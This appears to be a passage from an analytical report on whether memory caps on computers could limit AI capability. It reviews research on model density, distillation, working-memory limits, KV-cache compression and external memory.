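To find the numerator, the researchers trained six small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating a model's size to how well it predicts correct answers, and another relating that to its test score, using larger published models to fill in the top of the range. Reading the curves backwards gives the model size that matches a given score. They did this for 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

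The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 roughly matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier. In the published version of the study, which covers 51 models released up to April 2025, the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025).

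Longer training is part of the reason. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By 2025, developers were using about 20 times more data than an influential 2022 study had recommended for getting the most from a given amount of computation. This is expensive for the developer, but it gives a better model of the same size. Cleaner data helps too, as do training methods that reward correct answers.

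The trend can't continue forever. If the doubling every 3.5 months continued, everything a 7-billion-parameter model can do in 3.5 GB would fit into 512 KiB in less than four years. That is impossible for knowledge, because the larger model can store thousands of times more facts than can fit in 512 KiB. The estimate also depends on which tests are used, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and developers have a strong incentive to do well on popular ones.

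In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested whether knowledge follows the same trend, using about 1,300 questions in seven levels of obscurity. They cover facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a computer scientist whom few people cite. Reasoning hardly helps with these questions. Even if a model can narrow a founding year down to a range of five centuries, it still needs about 9 bits of stored information to identify the year.

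Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The share of correct answers grew by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts growth of 1.29 points a month. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token.

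The method is too coarse to detect small improvements, and it underestimates the knowledge of models that decline to answer. But the gap between 0.13 and 1.29 is large. A fixed cap in bytes would therefore limit how much a model can memorize about as much in a few years as it does now, while allowing its reasoning to keep improving. To hold reasoning scores constant, a regulator would have to halve the cap every three or four months for as long as the trend lasted.

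### What fits on one consumer GPU

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming GPU match the performance that the best model in the world had, on average, 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch calculated the largest model each GPU could hold with 4-bit weights, leaving room for a cache of 8,000 tokens and some working space. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between them.

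| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

A typical case is EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, one percentage point less than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

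Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. One example in its data is Hunyuan 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent. It is listed at 61% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, but at only 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with Claude's 77%. A regulator who looked only at the science questions would conclude that about 2 GB is enough to match a frontier model from ten months earlier. The longest lag in the table is for users' votes, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions.

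The scores also come mostly from outside testers and developers, who don't generally test the 4-bit versions that would fit on the GPU. A context of 8,000 tokens is short for a model that reasons at length, so in practice less memory would be left for weights. On the other hand, Epoch left out models that fit only with offloading or harsher quantization, and including them would have shortened the lag a little.

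As of late November 2026, Epoch's list of research on open models had no newer estimate for consumer GPUs. The closest thing to an update is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which tracks the best open model that runs at a usable speed on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026, but the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47.

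| Date | Model | Size when quantized | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | about 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB | 33 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 46 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.8 GB | 47 |

A score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10, so the article overstates this trend when it calls it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The scores are also for the full-precision versions of the models. Still, a 16 GB cap in May 2026 would have left room for the weights of a model clearly better than any a 128 GB laptop could run seven months earlier.

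DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up more than five times as much space as Qwen3.6 27B but scores only one point higher on this index. If Bojie Li's results apply to these models, the larger one should know far more obscure facts, but such knowledge evidently adds little to the score.

### Whether small models need large ones

Supporters of a cap on every computer could reasonably object that these trends depend partly on large models. Many good small models get part of their ability from distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the output of a large "teacher". The cap would forbid the teachers, and progress in small models might then stop.

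Distillation works. DeepSeek used the output of its large reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | about 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
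| 7B student | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

*The sizes are calculated. The scores are for versions with more bits per weight.*

The 32B student achieves most of the teacher's scores and takes up about a twentieth of the space. The smallest student solves most of the MATH problems, which are easier than AIME's, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In its newsletter, Epoch doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

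It is harder to say how much of this depends on the teacher. The best comparison may be in DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, instead of on R1's output. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA. The version trained on R1's output scored about 26 points higher on the hardest mathematics (AIME), 7 points higher on the science questions (GPQA) and 3 points higher on MATH.

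Six weeks after the distilled models, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it had trained mainly by trial and error. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 41 for the 32B model distilled from R1. So a large teacher may be more a shortcut than a necessity. But these comparisons aren't clean, because the Qwen models had probably already been trained on text written by larger models. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a modern small model trained only on human text with one that had a teacher.

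Xiao and colleagues give another reason to doubt that teachers explain most of the trend. They found that when developers made a smaller version of a model by distillation or by pruning (removing less important weights), the smaller version usually had a lower density than the original. The densest models were not made simply by shrinking larger ones, though some of their training data may still have come from larger models.

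A universal cap would remove teachers, but it would also limit training more directly. Ordinary training needs at least 12 bytes per parameter, so a machine with 8 MiB in total could train a model of only about 700,000 parameters, even though it could run one with 17 million. The machine would also need a source of training text. Developers could connect many small machines, as they do with GPUs today, unless the cap prohibited that too.

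The objection is weaker for models that already exist. A student model keeps its abilities after its teacher is gone, and the teacher's output is also easy to store. R1's students needed only around 4 billion tokens of it, according to Epoch AI, which is perhaps 16 GB of text. If a cap applies only to users' machines, or exempts large developers, the teachers can still run and the objection doesn't apply.

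### Cogliati's thresholds

Cogliati's case for very small computers rested partly on how much language fits into them. The table converts the thresholds into model sizes.

| Cap | Cogliati's view | 4-bit parameters | Knowledge with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe | 131,000 | 131,000 bits |
| 512 KiB | Probably too small for fluent language | 1.05 million | 1.05 million bits |
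| 8 MiB | Probably safe | 16.8 million | 16.8 million bits |
| 4 GiB | Unknown | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion bits |

*Knowledge is calculated at 2 bits per parameter, with no space set aside for the program or cache.*

512 KiB has room for about 17,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, and 8 MiB has room for about 300,000. Either amount is a lot for one subject but very little for a general assistant.

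Fluent language needs less space than Cogliati thought. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on many short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote new stories of several paragraphs in nearly perfect grammar. The smallest, with about a million parameters, mostly wrote correct sentences but were worse at keeping a story consistent.

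A model of that smallest kind could have 8 layers, activations of 64 numbers and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Its roughly 1.03 million parameters would take 517 KB at 4 bits per parameter. That would just fit into 512 KiB (524 KB) but leave less than 8 KB for the program and the cache, so a real system would need a slightly smaller vocabulary. The model uses 32 bytes per token, compared with the 100 bytes per word that Cogliati allowed, and can build longer words from several tokens. It is unclear how well it would write after quantization to 4 bits, since models this small have little redundancy.

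The 64 KiB threshold is better supported. The programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a story-writing model with only 260,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 512 tokens, but even at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 130 KB. Maciej Witkowiak later ran it on a Commodore 64, but only with a 2 MB memory expansion, which also shows why Cogliati was right to count all the memory a program can reach.

Writing a simple story takes far less ability than manipulating a person, which was Cogliati's concern. The TinyStories models can write about things familiar to a small child, such as pets, parks and lost toys, but can't hold a conversation about anything else. Even this ability came from training on stories generated by a model far larger than any of the caps would permit. So 512 KiB is enough for simple fluency, but there is no evidence that it is enough for general ability.

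The same is true of 8 MiB, though this is less certain. The smallest model in Bojie Li's set would take about 67 MB at 4 bits, eight times the limit. The smallest model distilled from R1, which solves more than a quarter of AIME problems, needs about 90 times the limit. Few developers have tried to make the most of the sizes in between, because phones and laptops have far more memory. The lack of capable models there may be due as much to low demand as to the limited space.

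Cogliati rated 4 GiB as unknown, but a machine with that much storage can now run a useful general-purpose model. Hunyuan 4B fits with space to spare, and its listed GPQA score is about twice the 31% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though benchmark tuning may explain part of the difference. If 4 GiB counts as dangerous, Cogliati's thousandfold safety margin would put the legal limit at about 4 MiB. That is enough for a model with 8 million 4-bit parameters, which can produce some well-written children's stories.

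## If working memory for a task is capped

A model's working memory, mostly the KV cache, grows with every token, so a memory cap could leave enough space for the weights but too little for the task.

### Working memory in people

The idea of capping an AI system's working memory comes from an analogy with people. Psychologists use "working memory" for the few pieces of information that a person can keep in mind and use at once. If a small working memory limits human reasoning, it might also limit a machine's. Trazzi and Yampolskiy based their short-term limit partly on Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items.

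People with more working memory tend to reason better. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, review three estimates of the correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimate was 0.48 in a meta-analysis of 86 samples, 0.85 in a reanalysis that addressed some shortcomings in that study's methods, and 0.72 in a separate meta-analysis of 14 data sets. The two higher figures combine several tests of each ability, which removes much of the measurement error. At a correlation of 0.72, working memory and reasoning share about half of their variation between people.

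That doesn't tell us what would happen if someone's working memory shrank. Hagemann and colleagues came closer to testing this by having 60 people solve visual puzzles from a standard reasoning test while doing a second task that occupied part of their working memory. Scores fell when the second task occupied the part that directs attention, but the choice of second task explained only 15% of the variation in scores. When the researchers replaced the puzzles with tests of working memory, the choice of second task explained 40%. So the second task clearly interfered with working memory, but it affected reasoning less.

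In one study, 20 days of practice improved people's performance on a working-memory task by 44% but didn't raise their reasoning scores.

Expertise can also let people remember far more than the usual limit. According to *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, two students with normal memories learned in the late 1970s to repeat more than 80 digits after several hundred hours of practice. They were athletes, and *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* reports that they remembered groups of digits as running times. For example, someone who follows athletics could store 9-5-8 as Usain Bolt's 100-metre record. *Can short-term memory be trained?* attributes such gains to long-term memory and finds little evidence that the short-term store itself gets bigger.

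The same number of slots can therefore hold very different amounts of information, depending on what a person already knows. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, which a cap on working memory alone doesn't change.

### What memory tests measure in a language model

The n-back task is a common test of working memory. People see one letter after another and say whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier, which gets much harder as *n* grows. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had a capacity limit much like a person's, with performance dropping sharply between 1-back and 3-back.

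*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that some models did the wrong task. Each model had to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time, because it kept comparing each letter with the one just before it instead of the one two back. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. After seeing worked examples of the easier versions, it judged 85% of letters correctly even on 10-back, where answering "different" every time would score 67%.

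Misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the errors. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that all of them got worse as *n* grew, mostly without drifting to a different task. They were especially likely to report a match when the current letter had appeared one step too early or too late. On 2-back, the median model wrongly reported a match in 79% of these cases.

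The whole sequence was still in the models' context, so they hadn't forgotten anything. Their trouble was that letters interfered with each other when the models used what they had stored. On 2-back, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activations could tell near misses from real matches almost perfectly, although the model barely distinguished them in its own answers. When Gong blurred the identity of the competing letters inside the models, performance improved in 42 of 43 cases. Qwen2.5-14B did better on 3-back with the blurring than on 2-back without it.

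More memory wouldn't fix that. A realistic cap wouldn't cause it either, because Gong's whole prompt is roughly 300 tokens and would take up only 44 MB in Qwen3-4B's cache.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 54 open models with human data and found another mismatch. On lists of nine digits, the models averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for people. When repeating three digits backwards, the models averaged only 61%, compared with 96% for people. A shortage of storage wouldn't make three digits harder than nine. Hou and colleagues warn that these scores don't measure capacity, because the digits stay visible to the model.

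So the human correlation is weak evidence about memory caps, and the tests borrowed from psychology aren't much better. The useful experiments are those that shrink the model's actual memory.

### A limit on copying

Most language models are transformers, whose working memory grows because they add an entry to the KV cache for every token. Some newer designs instead compress all the earlier text into a "state" of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that such a model can't reliably copy a random string that contains more bits than its state can hold.

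The proof uses the same counting argument that limits how many facts a memory can hold. Once the model has read the string, all it has left of it is the state, and a state of *b* bits allows at most 2ᵇ different copies. If the string consists of *L* tokens, each drawn at random from *D* possibilities, there are Dᴸ equally likely strings. This gives

chance of a perfect copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

Suppose the state has 10 bits. It then has 1,024 possible values, enough to distinguish all 1,024 strings of 10 bits. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so the model can copy at most a quarter of them correctly. For strings of 20 bits, it can copy at most about one in a thousand correctly.

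Neither a larger set of weights nor more computing time changes this, so the cap reduces what the system can do, not just its speed. But the limit is very generous. The 24 bytes that Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow for short-term memory could hold 57 random digits, about eight times as many as most people can repeat.

The theorem also assumes that the model reads the string once and then has to reproduce all of it. Jelassi and colleagues tried an easier task, in which the model had to find a short sequence in a string and output what came next. Fixed-state models did this perfectly when they were given the short sequence before the string, even on strings longer than any in training, because they could ignore everything else. They did badly on longer strings when the sequence came afterward. An operator whose computer has little memory can often work around this problem by putting the question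 before the text.

### Copying in practice

Real fixed-state models fail well before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a fixed-state design, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. In another test, the models trained on strings of at most 50 letters. As the test strings grew longer than that, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

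Ready-made models showed a similar gap. The researchers put a phone book in the prompt and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

The larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store the text, so lack of space doesn't explain this. When the researchers shuffled the words of ordinary passages, both kinds of model copied them less well, and Mamba's copying worsened much more. Ordinary English is predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store, much as the students' digits took up less room once the students had turned them into running times.

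Training explains much of the gap. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) tested a fixed-state model with about 340 million parameters on copying passages of 4,096 tokens. They supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so one mistake didn't affect later predictions. After ordinary training, the model predicted about 50% of the tokens correctly, no better than if it had never seen the passage. After training on copying, it got 99.8% right with a state of the same size. After further copying training on longer passages, it got 98% right on passages of 16,384 tokens.

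As it improved at copying, the specialized model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, where its accuracy fell from 49% to 22%. A milder approach worked better. The researchers repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context. One fixed-state model trained this way scored 48.9% at extracting facts from documents, close to an ordinary transformer's 52.1%, and became slightly worse at general language prediction.

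Models could probably store still more in the same amount of memory. In a simpler test with random tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto's models could copy about one token for every 30 numbers in the state. If each number takes 16 bits, the model uses 480 bits to store a token that contains 12 bits of information. Transformers are even more wasteful by this measure. Qwen3-4B uses 147,456 bytes of cache per token, although about 17 bits are enough to identify a token in its vocabulary. However, those bytes also hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to recompute.

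Having enough memory doesn't guarantee a correct copy either. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and Huang, 2026) reports that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but often stop too early or too late when copying a long run of repeated characters. A model normally finds its place by matching the last few tokens it wrote to the original, which doesn't work when those tokens match many places in the run.

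### Two ways to shrink the cache

Copying is an extreme test of exact recall. Reasoning needs less of it but produces so much text that the cache still becomes a problem. The two main ways to shrink a transformer's cache are quantizing it, as with the weights, and eviction, which deletes the entries for some tokens.

In October 2026, Runguo Li's *Spend Bytes on Breadth* compared them under very tight limits, using three reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science problems. Li limited the cache for generated text to the space that 512 or 1,024 tokens take up when stored at 16 bits per number. The prompt stayed in memory in full and didn't count towards the limit.

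With eviction alone, the system regularly deleted the tokens that had recently received the least attention. The alternative, which combined eviction with lower precision, kept the latest 128 or so tokens at 16 bits, stored older ones at 2, 3 or 4 bits, and evicted tokens only when it ran out of space. With older tokens stored at 2 bits, the space for 512 full-precision tokens could hold about 2,400, and the space for 1,024 could hold about 5,700.

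These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each.

| Cache for generated text | Correct answers | Attempts that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 65.4% | 14% |
| 512-token budget, eviction only | 5.8% | 94% |
| 512-token budget, 4 bits | 21.7% | 73% |
| 512-token budget, 2 bits | 41.2% | 51% |
| 1,024-token budget, eviction only | 11.7% | 82% |
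| 1,024-token budget, 4 bits | 50.4% | 45% |
| 1,024-token budget, 2 bits | 62.9% | 19% |

A tight memory cap can therefore severely reduce a model's accuracy, but the size of the cap doesn't reliably predict by how much. With the same weights and the same 1,024-token budget, accuracy was either 11.7% or 62.9%, depending on how the system used the memory. When the system relied on eviction, doubling the budget changed accuracy by much less than the gap between those two figures.

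On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's full cache reached an average of 2.53 GB, and the two budgets cut this to roughly 0.11 and 0.19 GB, including the prompt.

The other models were less sensitive. With eviction and a 512-token budget, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's R1 fell from 41.2% to 20.4% on the same problems, while a distilled version of Llama fell only from 31.2% to 26.2%. Eviction with fewer bits beat eviction alone in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, test and budget that Li compared, by an average of 17.4 percentage points.

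Choosing more carefully which tokens to evict helped surprisingly little. Li tried six eviction methods. On the two distilled models, deleting tokens at random worked about as well as choosing them by attention, and on Qwen3-8B it worked better. Even perfect foresight wouldn't solve the problem, since in a separate check, keeping the 10% of tokens that would later matter most still lost about 13% of the attention the model would have given to earlier text. During long reasoning, the model keeps returning to old results, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

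Where the system keeps tokens also affects its accuracy. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasonAlloc* that some attention heads needed nearly 500 tokens to retain most of their attention, while others in the same layer needed fewer than 50. Giving a larger share of the cache to the heads that needed more tokens improved accuracy, and the gains were largest with budgets of 128 to 512 tokens.

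Storing tokens too coarsely makes a system much less accurate. When Li tried about 1 bit per number, accuracy fell to between 0 and 12% on a set of older AIME problems. The best precision also varied. Qwen3-8B did best at 2 bits, but the distilled Llama with the smaller budget had higher average accuracy at 4 bits than at 2.

Li simulated the low-precision storage and did not measure the speed of a complete system. In a separate timing test, each step of attention took about four times as long over the larger number of 2-bit tokens as over the few tokens left after eviction. All three models are small by current standards, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger ones.

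### Runs that never reach an answer

When Qwen3-8B got a problem wrong under eviction, it had usually kept reasoning until it hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens without giving an answer. Across AIME 2024 and 2025, this happened in 91% of attempts with a 512-token budget and eviction alone, compared with 40% for the 2-bit version and 10% with no cap.

One example was a lottery problem that the model solved every time with a full cache. With eviction, it found the correct probability, 1/115, about 8% of the way through its output. It then recounted the winning tickets, got the same result, wrote that it might have misread the question, and started again. The sentence giving the probability as 1/115 appeared 23 times before the run ended partway through another count.

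Li suspects that eviction deletes the record of a check along with its result, leaving the model with no sign that the check was done. A 2-bit cache keeps the record at lower precision. The frequency of the word "wait", which these models often write before going back over something, fits this explanation. On AIME 2024, the word appeared 6.4 times per thousand tokens with eviction, 5.0 with the 2-bit cache and 3.7 with the full cache. Li hasn't tested the explanation directly, which would mean checking whether the earlier work was still in the cache each time the model began to repeat it.

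Li let the unfinished attempts continue to 38,912 tokens, the length that Qwen's developers suggest for competition problems. With a full cache, 22 of 49 finished, but with eviction and the 512-token budget, only 2 of 437 did. This suggests that eviction did more than slow the model down, although the extension was fairly short and doesn't prove that the other attempts would never have finished.

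Forcing an answer helped only partly. Li cut off unfinished runs of the 2-bit version on a set of older problems and made the model answer immediately. About 15% of Qwen3-8B's runs then gave the correct answer, but almost none of the distilled models' runs did.

Endless reasoning doesn't explain every loss, because the distilled Qwen usually finished and often gave a wrong answer. On attempts that finished with the 512-token budget and eviction, it was right 21.9% of the time, compared with 42.5% with the full cache on the same problems.

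### Spending memory on weights or on reasoning

Li capped the cache but not the roughly 16 GB of weights. A hardware limit can't easily do that, because weights and cache normally share the same accelerator memory. Someone who needed a single answer from Qwen3-8B could store its weights at 8 bits instead of 16. By Kim and colleagues' figures, that frees about 6 GB, more than twice what the full cache took on average in Li's AIME tests, so the drop to 5.8% wouldn't happen.

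Li's budgets make more sense for a busy server, where sixty-four full caches of average size would take up about 160 GB, ten times as much as the shared weights.

Kim and colleagues tested 1,700 combinations of model size, weight precision, answer length, number of parallel answers and cache compression to find how best to divide the memory. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and counted the weights and the cache towards the same total.

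On AIME 2025, the best use of extra memory depended on whether the model's weights took up more or less than about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4B model at 8 bits. Below that size, it was better to use the memory for a larger or more precise model than for longer reasoning. Above it, longer reasoning was the better use until accuracy levelled off.

| Total memory | Less accurate | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
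| About 2.6 GB | 0.6B model at 8 bits, 18,000 tokens | 1.7B model at 8 bits, 6,000 tokens |
| About 3.9 GB | 1.7B model at 8 bits, 18,000 tokens | 4B model at 4 bits, 10,000 tokens |

*Totals are calculated from the paper's sizes for weights and cache.*

In both cases, the more accurate choice is also faster because it generates fewer tokens. The last one would just fit into the 4 GiB that Cogliati rated as unknown. With more than 10 GB in total, the best combinations all used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens.

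Having a model write several answers and take the most common one was also a good use of memory only for models above 4.2 GB. For smaller models, the memory taken up by the extra caches would have helped more if used for weights.

The best precision for weights depended on the task. On GPQA's science questions, 4-bit weights generally made the best use of memory. On AIME, 8 or 16 bits did better, and the 8B model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits. These results fit poorly with the finding by Liu, Sun and colleagues that 4-bit weights barely reduce reasoning models' performance. They also go against the idea that quantization harms knowledge more than reasoning, although GPQA tests both. The safest conclusion is that 4-bit weights need testing on the task in question.

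The 4.2 GB threshold isn't universal. It comes from tests of one family of models, mostly on one mathematics test, generating one answer at a time. When 16 answers were generated together using one copy of the weights, larger models became more attractive, and the 0.6B model was never the best choice.

Compressing the cache improved the results further. Kim and colleagues found that eviction worked better than quantization for models below the line and about equally well above it. Li's results don't contradict this, because Kim and colleagues tested the two methods separately and let eviction keep 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, many more than Li did. At Li's budgets, even a 2-bit cache couldn't hold a long answer without some eviction.

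### Models trained to work with a small cache

All these models learned to reason with a full cache and were then run with a damaged one. Developers can instead train a model to work with less cache. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B this way in October 2026.

The model writes in blocks of 512 tokens. At the end of each block, the system feeds it "pause tokens", which produce no text but can attend to everything in the block. The system keeps the pause tokens' keys and values as a summary of the block and deletes the block's own cache. On average, each layer keeps 128 entries per block, a quarter of the original number.

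The model learns what to put in the summaries without explicit instructions. During training, it has to predict the next token using only the summaries of earlier blocks. If a summary leaves out something important, later predictions get worse, and training adjusts the weights to preserve it next time.

The researchers tested the model on 446 competition problems, with eight attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same text with a full cache.

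| Method | Cache entries per 512 tokens | Correct answers | Attempts that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 512 | 43.8% | 3.4% |
| AbridgeKV | 128 | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| R-KV, larger budget | 144 | 42.6% | 31.7% |
| R-KV, smaller budget | 74 | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| LightThinker | 97 | 33.3% | 5.4% |

The 0.8-point difference between AbridgeKV and the full cache could be chance. AbridgeKV's answers were about as long as usual, so the model wasn't making up for lost information by writing more. With AbridgeKV, a busy H100 GPU finished problems 3.2 times as fast because it could generate more answers at once.

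R-KV, an eviction method that needs no training, was nearly as accurate with the larger budget, so eviction doesn't always cause the collapse that Li saw. But almost a third of its attempts reached the limit. Simpler eviction methods with a quarter of the cache lost 7 to 20 points on a subset of the problems.

Training a model to summarize its own reasoning isn't enough on its own. LightThinker is also trained to do this, and it lost about 10 points even after Cai and colleagues retrained it on their data. The position assigned to each summary matters too. AbridgeKV gives each summary a position inside the block it replaces, so the model treats it as part of that stretch of text. In a version that divided the cache equally among layers, moving the summaries to positions after the block lowered the score by 6.2 points.

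A model with this kind of training might still work under a cap that was set by shrinking an ordinary model's cache until it failed. Under a total cap of 4 GB, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits has room for about 11,000 tokens. If the cache were 3.5 times smaller per token, the same space would hold nearly 39,000, enough for the 32,000-token answer that didn't fit before. This assumes the method works as well with 4-bit weights, which Cai and colleagues didn't test. The training used 2 billion tokens, but it could take place on a larger machine.

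AbridgeKV only slows the growth of the cache, so a long enough task would still fill it. In *Training Large Reasoning Models Efficiently via Progressive Thought Encoding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the cache at a fixed size. When it fills up, the system uses the tokens it is about to delete to update a small, fixed-size set of extra weights. A distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama trained this way averaged 45.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 35.1% after similar training in which the system just deleted the oldest reasoning. Two smaller models gained 3 to 5 points.

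However, these answers were at most 3,072 tokens long, a tenth of the length at which Li's models had trouble. It is still unclear whether a cache of truly fixed size can support reasoning over tens of thousands of tokens.

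## If the system can still reach notes, files and search

A system that is short of working memory can write notes to a file, query a database or search the web, and read back only what it needs for the next step, instead of keeping everything it has read in its cache. A 4 MB text file can hold about a million English tokens, which would take up 147 GB in Qwen3-4B's cache. But the model has to find the right passage and process it again each time.

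### Any computation, one step at a time

In theory, a large enough external memory can make up for any shortage of working memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this for Google's 540-billion-parameter model Flan-U-PaLM, without changing its weights.

On its own, a model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, which restricts what it can compute. Schuurmans connected the model to a store that maps names to values, and ran this loop:

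1. A small program takes the prompt stored under the name "op" and fills in any values it refers to.
2. The model completes the prompt.
3. The program looks for assignments in the model's output and saves them in the store. One of them puts the next prompt under "op".

The program only matches simple patterns and keeps a counter, so it couldn't do general computation by itself.

Schuurmans used the loop to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm written on its tape. The store holds the tape, and the machine has 15 states and two symbols. For each state and symbol, the model has to give the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. One state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt and tested all 29. Every answer was correct, and no other prompt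 can come up, so the simulation stays correct however long it runs.

A cap on a model's own working memory doesn't rule out any computation if the external store is unlimited, much as a counter machine needs only two registers to simulate any Turing machine. But each step changes at most one symbol in the store and requires a full run of a huge model. At one second per step, a billion steps would take about 32 years.

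The result also doesn't depend on what the model knows. A table with 29 entries could replace all 540 billion parameters, and somebody still has to write the algorithm on the tape. Models of the time struggled to do even the table's small job. Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions, and some other models failed altogether.

A separate store isn't strictly necessary. According to *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), an unaided language model can also simulate a universal Turing machine if its chain of thought can grow without limit, because the text it writes then serves as the memory.

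### Long arithmetic with a small memory

In practice, a model also has to learn to use the store. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) examines this in fixed-state models such as Mamba, whose working memory doesn't grow. It proves that such a model, working alone, fails once a task has too many possible answers for its working memory to distinguish, for the same reason that it can't copy a long random string. Longer reasoning doesn't help, and neither does a single use of a tool, because its result still has to pass through working memory before the model writes its answer. With repeated tool use and the right training examples, the model can learn any task that a computer can do, at any length.

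In the main experiment, the tool gave the model pointers that it could move one token left or right through the text to read the token there. The model's output was added to the text, so it could read its own notes later. The researchers trained models on worked examples of long addition with numbers of up to five digits. Mamba then added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake in any step. A transformer with the same training failed on longer numbers, so having more internal memory was no advantage here. Without the tool, or with only one use of it, the models barely got beyond the lengths they had trained on.

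| Task | Largest size in training | Largest size solved by Mamba | Accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one- or two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 98% |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 8 disks | 12 disks | 49% |

*1,000 was the largest size tested for the first two tasks. The Hanoi result is the best of ten training runs.*

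The puzzle is harder to extend because each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, from 255 moves with 8 disks to 4,095 with 12.

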